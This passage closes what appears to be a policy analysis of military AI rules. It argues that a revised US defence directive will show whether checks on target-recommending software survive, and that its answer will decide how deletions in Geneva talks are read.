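The revised directive will therefore be a fair test of the defenders' reply. If it keeps those checks and extends them to software that recommends targets, American rules will cover the largest gap in the table, although the results may stay secret. If the Pentagon drops the checks, the deletions in Geneva will look more like a change in the rules than a dispute over who sets them.
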